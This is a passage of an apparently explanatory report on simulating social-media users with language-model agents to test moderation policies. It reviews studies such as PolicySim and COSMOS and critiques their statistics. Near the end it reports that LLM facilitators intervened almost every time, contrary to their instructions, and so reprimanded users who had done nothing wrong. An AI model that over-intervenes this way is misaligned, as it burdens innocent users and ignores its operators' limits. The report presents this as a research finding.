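| The user's earlier posts on similar matters | 2 to 10% harder to detect |
| Fine-tuning | Mixed; some models became much easier to detect |

An abstract description such as "a nurse who is interested in local politics" apparently gives the model little useful information, while Dana's replies show how she writes.

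Münker and colleagues, by contrast, consider fine-tuning necessary. They compared each agent's reply with what the real person had written in the same place. For English replies, fine-tuning raised the share of matching words from 17% to 39%. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Münker and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model. In Pagan and colleagues' test, instruction-tuned models gained most from fine-tuning, and the damage occurred mainly among base models. Quayside could reasonably fine-tune if it starts from an instruction-tuned model, and try real examples first if it starts from a base model.

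The studies also measured different things. Pagan and colleagues found that the set-ups that were hardest to detect produced text further in meaning from what the person had actually said. On Bluesky, median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. An agent can therefore sound more human while being a worse guide to what the person it simulates would say.

A simulated user also has to decide whether to reply at all. Münker and colleagues trained a separate model for this, and on English data it was right about 97% of the time. But they tested it on equal numbers of posts that users had answered and ignored, and in a real feed people ignore nearly everything. Suppose Dana answers 100 of 10,000 posts. At the same error rates, the model would reply to 97 of those and to about 277 of the 9,900 posts Dana ignored, so the simulated Dana would reply almost four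 times as often as the real one. Builders can correct this by requiring a higher score before the agent replies, if they know how often real users reply.

### PolicySim

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a simulator for testing how a platform's recommendations and limits on visibility affect its users. It builds its agents from 924 Twitter accounts concerned with politics, using at most 20 tweets from each.

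The process starts with the profile, which a language model writes after reading the account's tweets and details such as its follower count. The model infers who the user probably is, what interests them, how they write, and how they interact with others. For Dana the result might be "health worker; parking and schools; short, sarcastic sentences; replies more than she posts".

Next comes supervised fine-tuning. Each training example pairs a prompt x, made up of a topic and a profile, with the response y that the real user gave, meaning both the action and any text. Training adjusts the model to make the real responses more probable. Formally, it minimises

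−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the next piece of text in the response. The loss is small if the model gave each successive piece a high probability.

The last stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The better response, y⁺, is again what the real user did. The worse one, y⁻, is something that the original, untuned model produced for the same prompt and that differed from the real response in meaning or in the type of action. Suppose Dana really wrote "Oh, give it a rest", and the untuned model suggested "I understand your concern, but let's stay respectful". Training minimises

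−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from the end of the previous stage, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the differences count. At the start π equals π₀, the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of Dana's real reply and halves that of the polite one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626.

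This design suits moderation research because the rejected responses reflect the untuned model's own tendencies. If that model is too polite, the training directly penalizes its politeness.

Huang and colleagues tested the agents by checking how often each one chose the same type of action, such as posting or retweeting, as the real user.

| Set-up | Matching actions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
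| Random baseline | 36.1% | 25.3 |
| Same model, prompted only | 60.6% | 26.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.4% | 22.9 |
| Preference optimisation only | 53.9% | 24.4 |
| Both stages, no profile | 58.3% | 30.0 |
| Full PolicySim | 65.6% | 19.7 |

The full system has the best average over the paper's five runs, about 66%, but the spread is very large. If the standard deviations describe the variation between runs, and the runs are independent, the 5-point gain over simple prompting has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Even the 29-point lead over the random baseline is only about two standard errors. Noise could also explain why each training stage alone scored below the untuned model, which would otherwise be puzzling.

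The test also does not closely match what Quayside needs to know. An agent gets full marks for replying when the real user replied, whether the agent wrote a joke or an insult. PolicySim's text was closer to the users' real tweets than the untuned model's was, but Huang and colleagues did not compare how toxic the two were. When they applied the trained model to Weibo, a Chinese platform, they reported only ratings by another language model. Those ratings show whether the behaviour looks plausible, not whether Weibo users behave that way.

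### Too mild or too extreme

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) measured toxicity in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*. They modeled agents on 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 American election, then had each agent answer the same tweets as its human counterpart. About 5% of the humans' replies were toxic. Agents given only a numerical score for their user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies, whichever of six models they ran on.

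Other agents received the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets. These agents wrote toxic replies more often, and those based on Google's models exceeded the human rate of 5%. To see whether the agents were just imitating unpleasant users, the researchers ranked each reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in the agent's prompt. Faithful imitations would rank in the upper half as often as in the lower half. Replies from nearly all the models ranked mostly in the upper half, and those from Google's models were often more toxic than anything in the prompt.

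Political views shifted in the same way. When DeepSeek's agents stood in for Republicans, the share of replies with a Republican slant rose from about 45% to 95% once the agents had the users' past tweets. When they stood in for neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The agents also used far more emojis and hashtags than people did. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's output as in the real replies. Nudo and colleagues call this tendency to overstate a user's most conspicuous traits "generative exaggeration". They suspect that training teaches models to rely on slogans and labels because those predict the surrounding words well, but they did not test this.

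The results cover single replies about American politics, where exaggeration may be at its worst. Quayside still faces an awkward choice, because real examples also made the text in Pagan and colleagues' study harder to detect. Agents with thin profiles would rarely trigger the warning, while agents with rich profiles might trigger it too often and for the wrong people, because the model can turn a neutral user into a partisan who gets into quarrels the real person would never have.

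Agents can become abusive without anyone asking them to. Chirper.ai is a social network on which every account is a language-model agent that a human has set up with a short description. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 7.7 million Chirper.ai posts and comments with 16 million posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers used mostly by people. A classifier labelled as harassment 1.50% of the agents' posts and 0.40% of the posts by Mastodon's automated accounts. Of the agents whose descriptions contained nothing abusive, 31% still posted some abuse.

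The agents produced different kinds of abuse in roughly the same proportions as Mastodon's human users, even though nobody had designed them to match. When Zhu and colleagues ranked five categories by how common they were, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The amounts are harder to interpret, partly because Mastodon posts are relatively mild. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) followed people who had moved there from Twitter and found that 5.49% of their tweets were toxic, compared with 2.80% of their Mastodon posts. If the same people are about half as toxic on a different site, a profile cannot determine how rude an agent should be, so Quayside has to calibrate its agents on its own site.

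A correct total can also hide errors in its parts. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated Voat, a forum similar to Reddit, and came fairly close to the real site's average toxicity (0.143 in the simulation, 0.119 on Voat). But simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated replies were only 0.85 times as toxic. Quayside's warning applies only to replies, so a simulator with this fault would show too few warnings even though its average toxicity was slightly too high.

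### The accounts that cause much of the harm

Averages are especially misleading in moderation because some users do far more harm than others. Suppose Quayside has 1,000 users. Ten of them write 20 insults a week each, and the other 990 write one every five weeks. That makes 200 + 198 = 398 insults a week, or about 0.4 per user. A simulation of 1,000 identical agents that each write 0.4 insults a week would match the total but get the effect of a ban wrong. Banning the ten worst real users would remove about half of the insults, while banning any ten agents would remove 1%. If the warning cut ordinary users' insults by 20% and had no effect on the worst ten, total insults would fall by about 10%, but a simulation of only ordinary users would predict 20%.

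Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) made the largest measurement of this concentration in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, using 18 months of comments. They counted 14 million toxic comments, all posted by 3.1% of accounts. They classed an account as toxic only if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, so a looser definition would have attributed toxic comments to more accounts.

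Within that 3.1%, Kumar and colleagues attribute 71% of the toxic comments to occasional abusers, who posted only a handful each, and classify 4.3% of the abusive accounts as serial abusers. The abusive accounts also wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, most of them harmless. Two studies of Twitter found a similar pattern. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that moderately toxic users contributed the largest share of toxic tweets, and *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that a significant fraction of users post at least some toxic content. A simulated pilot of a warning therefore depends heavily on simulating occasional abusers accurately, while a pilot of a ban depends more on the serial abusers.

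Small simulations are likely to leave out the serial ones altogether. If 1% of users are heavy offenders, the probability that 30 randomly drawn agents include none is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

So about three in four such simulations would test a moderation policy on a population with no heavy offenders. Quayside would need 299 agents for a 95% chance of including at least one. With 1,000 agents it would have ten on average, but the number could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 16, and the total number of insults would vary with it. Kumar and colleagues' figures put serial abusers at only about 0.13% of Reddit accounts, so even 1,000 agents would include just one or two.

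Survey researchers oversample rare groups and then weight the results. Quayside could create 15 heavy offenders and 15 ordinary users, then weight the heavy group's average by 0.01 and the ordinary group's by 0.99. With the figures above, this gives the correct average of 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.4 insults per user. The method works if the agents react to fixed posts one at a time. If they talk to each other, it fails because of interference. Half of the accounts in every feed would be heavy offenders, and weighting the results afterwards could not undo their effect on the ordinary agents. An interactive simulation needs either a large population or a rule for how often each agent meets an offender.

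Heavy offenders may also be a different sort of user. *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (Qayyum, Ikram and colleagues, 2023) found a median toxicity of 0.40 among the worst 1% of about 138,000 profiles, compared with 0.15 among the rest. The profiles came from earlier datasets on abuse, so the figures do not describe Twitter as a whole. A bot-detection tool classed just under half of the worst 1% as fake followers. If software runs some of those accounts, no person reads the warning, and an agent with an angry personality would be a poor model of them.

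A population of agents can develop its own harmful minority, but that minority may not behave like real users. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten of 30,528 authors on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, produced 20.5% of the harmful content. The most prolific of them kept posting near-identical messages, which looks more like templated spam than the posts of an angry person. Quayside would do better to model its heavy offenders on its own enforcement records than to wait for them to emerge in the simulation.

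### Languages, dialects and age groups

The models copy some groups much less well than others. Münker and colleagues repeated their work in German, and the results were far worse.

| After training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Words in replies that match the real reply | 39% | 15% |
| Correlation between the offensiveness of simulated and real replies | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Score for predicting who replies (1 is perfect) | 0.97 | 0.70 |

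They attribute the gap mainly to the models having originally been trained on more English text. They also collected far more replies in English (17.8 million) than in German (185,000), and they suspect that the tools for measuring offensiveness, which were built for English, are unreliable in German. The comparison can't separate these causes, but each would apply at least as strongly to a language with less online text than German. If Quayside operates in several languages, a good match in English is not evidence of a good match in the others.

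Much less is known about how well agents simulate minors and speakers of minority dialects. Münker and colleagues divide their results by language, Nudo and colleagues by political leaning and Pagan and colleagues by platform, but none reports results separately for teenagers or dialect speakers. Simulations of these groups may well be inaccurate, since Pew's synthetic respondents were especially inaccurate for Black adults and the digital twins were less accurate for people with less education. The agent might write a caricature of a dialect, and the classifier might label ordinary dialect words as insults or miss real insults.

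The best source of profiles for simulated teenagers is the posts of real ones, but these are also the hardest to justify copying, because the consent problem is most serious with users as young as 14. The alternative is to ask a model to write what it associates with being 14. Quayside could use an agent built this way in its simulation, but it would have no measured error to report with the result.

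## Building the simulated platform and applying the policy

Besides a profile, Dana's agent needs posts to read and ways to respond, and whoever builds the simulated platform has to supply both. Many of the builder's choices affect how many insults the agents write, who sees them and what an agent can do after a warning, even if they look like routine engineering.

### Feed, network, actions and time

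A simulated platform can be very simple. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), agents could only post, repost and follow one another, yet echo chambers formed and a small elite got most of the visibility. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more detailed simulator that imitates X or Reddit and can run up to a million agents.

Every simulator needs a rule for what each agent sees. The Reddit version of OASIS ranks posts by a "hot score", using a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

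h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 net upvotes ranks level with one that has 10 and appeared 12.5 hours later. A post with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes scores 0, while a new post with one net upvote scores over 10,000. Suppose Quayside used this formula with agents that downvote anything rude. Insults would sink out of sight before anyone could retaliate, and the simulated site would look calm with or without the warning. That is a problem even before asking whether agents react to a post's position in the feed as people do.

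The network determines which agents can encounter each other. In OASIS and in PolicySim, the simulator described in the previous section, agents can follow and unfollow each other, so the network changes during the run and the target of an insult can cut contact. The available actions also limit how agents can respond. OASIS has 21, including muting someone and doing nothing. If a simulator has no mute option, an insulted agent can only answer the insult or ignore it. An agent warned about a draft has to rewrite it if the simulator doesn't let agents cancel drafts.

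Builders also have to choose how much time each step represents. In OASIS a step lasts three minutes, and each agent has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day. A fifteen-minute quarrel therefore spans five steps, whereas hour-long steps would reduce it to a single exchange. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, built a simulator whose agents follow programmed rules instead of running on a language model, and fitted it to Italian tweets about vaccines. The median delay between a post and its first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation and 0.1 hours on Twitter. They consider this harmless for their purpose, since they count low-quality posts per day. Such a discrepancy would matter for Quayside, because its warning has to work while the user is still angry.

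Some of these settings matter more than others. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied one setting at a time in a network of 100 agents and measured how far agents interacted with others who shared their opinions. The probability that an agent was active in a given round affected the result with all four language models tested. The amount of history in the prompt affected it with three, and the number of recommended posts made little difference. Quayside can take activity rates from its logs, but it has no record of how many past posts a person has in mind when replying, so it would have to try several memory lengths.

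### Running simulated users on real code

A platform that owns its code can run simulated users on it instead of building an imitation of its feed. In 2020, before chatbots were good enough for this work, Facebook was already building a system called WW that ran bots on the company's real software, which had hundreds of millions of lines of code, while keeping them away from real users. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) explain in *WES* that the bots acted through an intermediate layer called the "mechanism". Engineers could try out a new restriction by changing what this layer allowed, without changing the platform's code. They could also give different groups of bots different rules and compare them, as in an A/B test.

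One use of simulation was to study fraud. A bot playing a scammer learned by trial and error, earning a reward for finding suitable victims, while simpler bots followed fixed rules to play the victims. The engineers then searched for changes to the mechanism that made the scammer fail.

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, how much a simulation uses the real platform, from end user realism, how closely the bots behave like people. Platform realism is enough for some purposes. Certain bugs in Facebook's messaging service could be found by having bots regularly send each other messages and watching the company's statistics for a drop in the number that arrived. Quayside could likewise use its own code to check that the warning appears at a score of 0.8 and that the cancel button works. But whether anyone would press the button depends on end user realism, which using real code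 does not improve.

### How the policy reaches the agent

A simulator can apply a policy by changing the agent's feed, by taking away an ability or by adding a message to its prompt. Huang and colleagues use the first method in PolicySim. Each account has an exposure probability, which is the chance that one of its posts passes the platform's filter. If Quayside lowered this from 1 to 0.2 for a rude account, about four in five of its posts would reach nobody. The other agents would not be told about the policy, but they would have different posts to react to.

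A ban takes away an agent's ability to post. The software stops asking the model for that agent's posts, so the direct effect is certain, and only the remaining agents' reactions need to be realistic. Whether the banned person would open a new account or move to another site is a separate question.

A warning's entire effect depends on how the model continues a text that contains it, and even the direction of the effect can be surprising. Fan Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, simulated the spread of hateful posts on the social network Bluesky and found that warning labels made them spread further. Huang calls this consistent with the implied-truth effect, but that effect, as the paper describes it, concerns posts without a label. Perhaps the label gave the model a clearer sign that a hostile user would like the post.

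The wording of the request also mattered. When Fan Huang asked models to play a user and say whether they would reshare a post, they often refused if the post was hateful. In a pilot, the simulated resharing rate was 0–5% for hateful content and 92% for harmless content. The study therefore asked the models to predict the probability that a user with a given profile would reshare the post. With the first wording, a researcher could easily have mistaken the models' refusals for evidence that people rarely reshare hateful posts.

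### Two runs that differ only in the policy

Running the same week twice, as only a simulation can, makes the estimate of a policy effect more precise if the two runs share as much as possible. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the numbers of insults with and without the warning, the variance of the measured effect is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Suppose the number of insults varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 40. If the two runs are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 57, which is enough to hide the true effect of −50 in the earlier example. If the runs share the same agents, topics and order of events, so that their totals correlate at 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 18.

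Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that paired runs can answer causal questions that a merely believable simulation cannot. One such question is how often a thread that turned into harassment without the policy would have stayed civil with it. If p₁ is the share of threads that escalate without the policy and p₀ the share with it, they estimate this probability as

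1 − p₀/p₁.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 simulated threads on Quayside escalate without the warning and 240 escalate with it. The formula gives 1 − 0.24/0.30 = 20%. It assumes that the warning never makes a thread worse, but Goyal and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since a warning may calm one thread and inflame another. If it calmed 100 threads and inflamed 40, the totals would be the same, but the true figure would be 100/300, or 33%, and the formula would give only a lower bound. Paired runs can reveal the problem because Quayside can compare each thread with its twin.

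But some twins will differ by chance, because adding any text to a prompt can change what the model writes, and one changed reply changes the replies that follow. To measure how many threads flip this way, Quayside could run a third version in which agents receive an irrelevant notice of the same length, such as one about a new privacy policy. Goyal and colleagues also stress that such estimates hold only for the simulated world, unless the simulator's escalation rates with and without the policy are close to the real ones.

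### COSMOS, step by step

The most complete example of paired runs for moderation is COSMOS, the simulator that Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti present in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*. They argue for simulation because platforms restrict access to data, toxic posts are rare, and field observation can't rule out hidden causes.

COSMOS has 30 agents. Their personality traits come from PANDORA, a collection of comments by Reddit users, some of whom had taken personality tests. Twenty-five profiles cover different combinations of traits, and five are deliberate outliers. Age, income, politics and other demographics follow their frequencies in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. For instance, one agent is a 30-year-old Republican man with a high income, very low agreeableness and very high neuroticism. Each run has 50 time steps.

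1. The software draws an action for the agent: a new post or a comment, with equal probability.
2. For a post, it draws one of 20 topics, half of them neutral, such as food, and half contentious, such as abortion. For a comment, it picks an existing text, with a probability proportional to e^(t/3), where t is the step in which the text appeared. A text therefore loses half of its chance of a reply about every two steps.
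3. For the run without moderation, the model writes the post or comment from the agent's profile and the topic or text.
4. For the run with moderation, the model writes the same contribution again. This time its prompt contains the moderated version of the conversation and the agent's latest warning, if there is one.
5. Google's Perspective classifier scores the moderated version. A score above 0.6 counts as a violation and triggers a warning or adds to the agent's count towards a ban.

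The offending text stays up, so a warning can only affect what the agent writes later. Quayside's warning would appear before publication and could stop the insult from being posted.

A language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random. COSMOS gives both versions the same random seed, a number that fixes these choices, so identical prompts produce identical text. The two versions are therefore the same until the first moderated agent writes again. Every later difference stems from the moderation, but not necessarily from the warning's meaning, since any added text could have changed the output.

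Fidone and colleagues tested generic warnings, personalised warnings and bans. The generic warning was a polite standard message about offensive language. For the personalised warnings, the same language model played a moderator and wrote a message based on the agent's profile and the offending text. The neutral version left the tone to the model, the empathetic version required a kind tone, and the prescriptive version required the message to invoke the moderator's authority. A ban took effect when an agent's violations exceeded a tolerance of 1, 2, 4 or 8, so a tolerance of 1 meant a ban at the second violation.

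### How closely the toxicity matched

Before these tests, Fidone and colleagues had to get the agents to write enough toxic text. They used an uncensored model, but it still wrote almost nothing toxic when the prompt did not mention toxic language. When the prompt allowed such language, 27% of the texts scored above 0.6. They settled on a third prompt, in which the agent decides whether to be toxic based on its personality and the topic or thread, and 8% of the texts then scored above 0.6.

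To compare the prompts, they measured how far the distribution of toxicity scores was from that of the real comments in PANDORA, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same ranges of scores, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log[P(i)/Q(i)],

which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The three prompts scored 1.37, 0.57 and 0.07. The last figure is a close match, but the researchers chose the prompt because it matched, so the figure shows successful calibration and is not an independent test. It also concerns agents that nobody had moderated. In the terms used earlier, it is evidence of baseline realism and leaves the policy effect open.

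### What the warnings achieved

COSMOS measures success by how much moderation changes the summed toxicity scores of all posts and comments. Fidone and colleagues ran five simulations, each with its own moderated counterparts. The means and standard deviations below are calculated from their figures for the individual runs.

| Warning | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
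|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −6% | +4% | −5% | −6% | +5% | −1.6% | 5.6 |
| Personalised, neutral | −9% | 0% | −8% | −11% | −11% | −7.8% | 4.5 |
| Personalised, empathetic | −10% | +6% | −6% | −2% | −5% | −3.4% | 6.0 |
| Personalised, prescriptive | −5% | +6% | −4% | −3% | −2% | −1.6% | 4.4 |

The generic warning, which most resembles Quayside's, reduced toxicity by 1.6% on average. The standard error of that mean is 5.6/√5 = 2.5 points. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, from −8.5% to +5.3%. That range includes both zero and a drop of 6.4%, the fall in offensive replies that Twitter measured, so five runs are too few to distinguish a useful effect from none. If the true effect were 2%, Quayside would need about 60 pairs of runs to have a good chance of detecting it, given this much variation. That is feasible in a simulation,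 and would be a better use of computing time than testing more warnings.

The neutral personalised warning did better. Its mean is −7.8%, with a standard error of 2.0 points, an interval from about −13% to −2%, and a p-value of about 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the warning had no effect. So this warning did change the agents' output, although the evidence is not strong. The study tried four warnings, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. The simplest correction is to multiply the unrounded p-value by four, which raises it to 0.07.

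Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation is more effective, a claim that rests on the gap between the two warnings within each run. The personalised warning did better in all five runs, by 6.2 points on average, but the interval for the gap is −13.1 to +0.7 points (p ≈ 0.07). Run 5, with a gap of 16 points, accounts for half of the total. The researchers' own tests compare the scores within each run. Of the neutral warning's four significant reductions, three were significant only at the 10% level. These tests treat the posts and comments as independent, although all of them came from the same 30 agents answering each other.

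The way COSMOS handled badly formatted outputs may have hidden part of the effect. In trials of the chosen prompt, about 28% of the model's outputs lacked the correct formatting. When this happened to a moderated text, COSMOS replaced it with the unmoderated version, which pulls the measured difference towards zero. But if 28% of the moderated texts were replaced, correcting for this would only change the generic warning's mean from −1.6% to about −2.2%.

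The personalised warning also had an advantage that Quayside could not reproduce. The simulated moderator received the agent's full profile, including its levels of neuroticism and agreeableness. Quayside doesn't know these things about its users, and many would object if it tried to find out. Results from human users are also less encouraging. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that intervened with users who posted toxic comments, estimated a treatment effect on mean toxicity of +0.024 with a standard error of 0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot conversation differs from a warning, but both are attempts to address people individually.

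### What the bans achieved

The bans had much larger effects. The first column of figures below is the average of runs 1, 2, 3 and 5. The last column is the remaining toxicity divided by the remaining content.

| Tolerance | Total toxicity | Posts and comments lost | Toxicity per remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −52% | 45% | about −13% |
| 2 | −38% | 32% | about −9% |
| 4 | −22% | 16% | about −7% |
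| 8 | −6% | 4% | about −2% |

At the lowest tolerance, bans cut total toxicity by about half, but they also removed 45% of all texts. Deleting the same share at random would have cut total toxicity by 45%. The remaining texts were only about 13% less toxic on average. Texts below the toxicity threshold made up 27 of the 45 percentage points removed. Fidone and colleagues also evaluated the ban as a classifier of toxic texts. Its average recall for toxic and harmless texts was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random choice.

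Part of this loss is an artefact of how COSMOS pairs its runs. The moderated run copies who acts, when, and which text they answer from the unmoderated one. If an agent was going to comment on a post whose author is now banned, the comment disappears too. A real user would probably scroll on and answer someone else. Verdolotti and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in 30 simulated networks, comparing deleting the worst accounts from a finished record with banning them during the simulation. For the methods that were good at finding harmful accounts, deletion afterwards significantly overstated the benefit, because in a live run the remaining users reshared more and offset part of the reduction. COSMOS is less rigid, since its agents write new text in the moderated run, but they can't replace the activity of a banned agent. Its estimates of both the toxicity removed by bans and the harmless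 content lost are therefore likely to be too high.

### Obedience and deterrence

On a real site, a warning works if it makes people think again or fear a penalty. In COSMOS, it is a paragraph in the prompt of a model trained to follow instructions. The agents' memory holds only the latest moderation message, not their earlier posts or quarrels. That message stays there until a new one replaces it or the run ends, whereas a person might forget a warning by the next morning.

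The warning also changes the agent's instructions. Without a warning, the agent must decide whether to use toxic language based on its personality and the topic or thread. After a warning, the prompt adds "past moderation" to this list. The two runs therefore differ both in the warning and in an explicit instruction to consider it. If toxicity falls, the measured policy effect includes both, so it is unclear how much of the drop would remain if agents were free to ignore the warning, as people are.

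The generic warning worked poorly, which is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. A model that simply followed instructions would have become much more polite when asked to avoid offensive language. But Fidone and colleagues had chosen an uncensored model and a prompt that made it suitably rude, and a more compliant model might have produced a very different result. The size of the effect thus depends on how obedient the chosen model is, which has nothing to do with Quayside's users. Quayside could at least use identical instructions in both runs and leave out any mention of past moderation.

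### One score for the trigger and the result

COSMOS uses Perspective scores both to decide which texts break the rules and to measure whether moderation worked, so any blind spot in the classifier affects both. Suppose a warned agent replaces "you idiot" with "I see that reading is still a challenge for you". If the classifier gives the second sentence a low score, the agent avoids another warning and the simulation records an improvement. Users who learn what the classifier misses would produce more such cases, much like the Twitter users who merely disguised their swear words.

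The remedy, for Quayside too, is to measure the outcome differently, ideally by having people rate a random sample of replies from both runs without knowing which run each came from. A second classifier would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes if its training data was similar.

### Agents that cannot stay silent

Fidone and colleagues set the probability of doing nothing in COSMOS to zero to save computation. A warned agent therefore can't drop the matter, which is one of the most natural responses to a warning. It has to write as often as before, so warnings don't reduce the amount of content. Real users might post less or leave, so the simulation can't show the benefit when a warning stops someone from posting an insult, or the harm when it silences a user.

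Giving agents the option to stay silent does not solve this by itself. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) offered their agents that choice before each comment, and the agents spoke 97.3% of the time. Four of the six models always spoke. A simulator for Quayside would need a separate rule, fitted to the site's logs, for how often people reply. However, the logs cannot show how often people would cancel a reply after a warning, because nobody has seen the warning yet.

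Fidone and colleagues acknowledge several of the simulator's limits. It has no likes, follows or reposts, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves out the effects of the social network. About 7% of the texts were failed outputs that did not resemble social media content. Language models may amplify social biases, and simulating a realistic number of users would be expensive. Most importantly, they write that people should assess the simulation, including how closely the simulated users' responses to moderation match those of real users. Until someone does that, the table of warnings shows only how one model reacts to certain prompts.

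### Assumptions that come back as findings

Tsirmpas and colleagues wanted to test language models as facilitators, who take part in a discussion to keep it constructive. They needed heated discussions for this, so they gave each simulated participant a 30% chance of being a troll. The trolls were toxic enough, but the other participants ignored them. The researchers then instructed participants to react to provocation. With this instruction, the ordinary participants became more toxic as the number of trolls rose. The instruction also made them more toxic in discussions without trolls.

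In the final simulation, the added instruction made other simulated users hostile when trolls were present. The result therefore doesn't show that trolls make real people hostile, though that may well be true. Tsirmpas and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the simulation with and without the instruction. They also found that with four of the six models, the instruction made the variety of the comments less like that of human discussions.

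In COSMOS, a less obvious case, the prompt for comments has the agent decide whether to use toxic language partly from the context of the thread. Fidone and colleagues nevertheless describe the spread of toxicity from a text to the replies below it, with a correlation of 0.39, as emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction without anyone having built it in. The prompt also names personality as a reason for being toxic. Disagreeable agents were more toxic, as disagreeable Reddit users are, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was stronger in the simulation (−0.32) than in the real data (−0.18).

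Assumptions in the software can also go unnoticed. Tsirmpas and colleagues gave the second-to-last speaker a 40% chance of speaking next and otherwise picked another participant at random. They note that a higher probability produces debates between two or three people. If Quayside used such a rule and then measured how long its simulated quarrels last, the result would largely reflect the probability it had chosen.

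Average toxicity was 0.184 without a facilitator and 0.03 to 0.04 lower with one, depending on the facilitator's instructions. Some or all of this drop may have occurred because the facilitator's comments displaced other participants' comments from the prompt, regardless of what the facilitator said. Each participant's prompt contained only the last three comments, and the facilitator could speak after every participant's comment. When it did, two of those three comments were the facilitator's own, so the participant had much less toxic text to react to.

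Their main finding is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the facilitators intervened almost every time they could, although they were instructed to intervene only when necessary. No prompt had asked for this behaviour, so the finding cannot simply repeat an assumption written into the prompts. It also depends less on whether the simulated participants resemble people, because it is about the facilitator, which a platform would use in the same form on its real site. If Quayside wanted a language model to write personalised warnings, a simulated pilot could similarly show whether the model reprimands users who have done nothing wrong.

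## Checking that the simulation resembles the real platform

Almost everything Quayside wants to learn about the warning depends on whether its simulated users resemble real ones. One exception is testing a model that writes warnings, which Quayside can do without knowing this. Researchers check the resemblance in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
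|---|---|---|
| People or models judge whether the output is believable | Text that readers recognise as artificial | Anything readers do not see, such as how often people reply |
| Simulated text resembles real text | Wrong topics or style | Wrong reactions to what others post |
| Distributions match, such as insults per user | A site that is too busy, too polite or short of heavy users | Right numbers that arise for the wrong reasons |
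| Group-level patterns match, such as who follows whom | Interactions that add up to an implausible community | A different process that produces the same pattern |
| Individuals match | Correct totals that come from reactions people do not have | Wrong reactions to a policy nobody has met yet |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because the check that matters most depends on the simulation's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, want builders to show operational validity, a term they take from the simulation specialist Robert Sargent. A model is operationally valid if its output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" across the conditions it is meant for. A simulator might predict quite well how many warnings Quayside would show in a day but be useless for predicting what people do after seeing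 one.

Few builders have shown that their simulation resembles the real platform. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers in which language-model agents interact with each other. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, meaning that somebody judged the output plausible or said it resembled a familiar social pattern. Another seven used objective comparisons only as supporting evidence. Most of the 35 reported a single run, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time. The review's search ended in March 2025, and some later studies have tried to do better.

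Larooij and Törnberg also object that validation of social media simulators tends to focus on the style of the text, which doesn't affect the result unless the algorithm under test reads it. Quayside's classifier reads the text of drafts, so their wording matters for the warning, at least where it changes their scores. It matters at least as much who starts a quarrel and how the other person responds.

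### What human judges notice

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of believability so far in *The Collective Turing Test*. They took real Reddit threads and had a language model rewrite every comment. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side and tried to pick the one people had written. The 203 participants made 1,205 choices and were right 61% of the time. They were right more often when GPT-4o had rewritten the comments (66%) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%).

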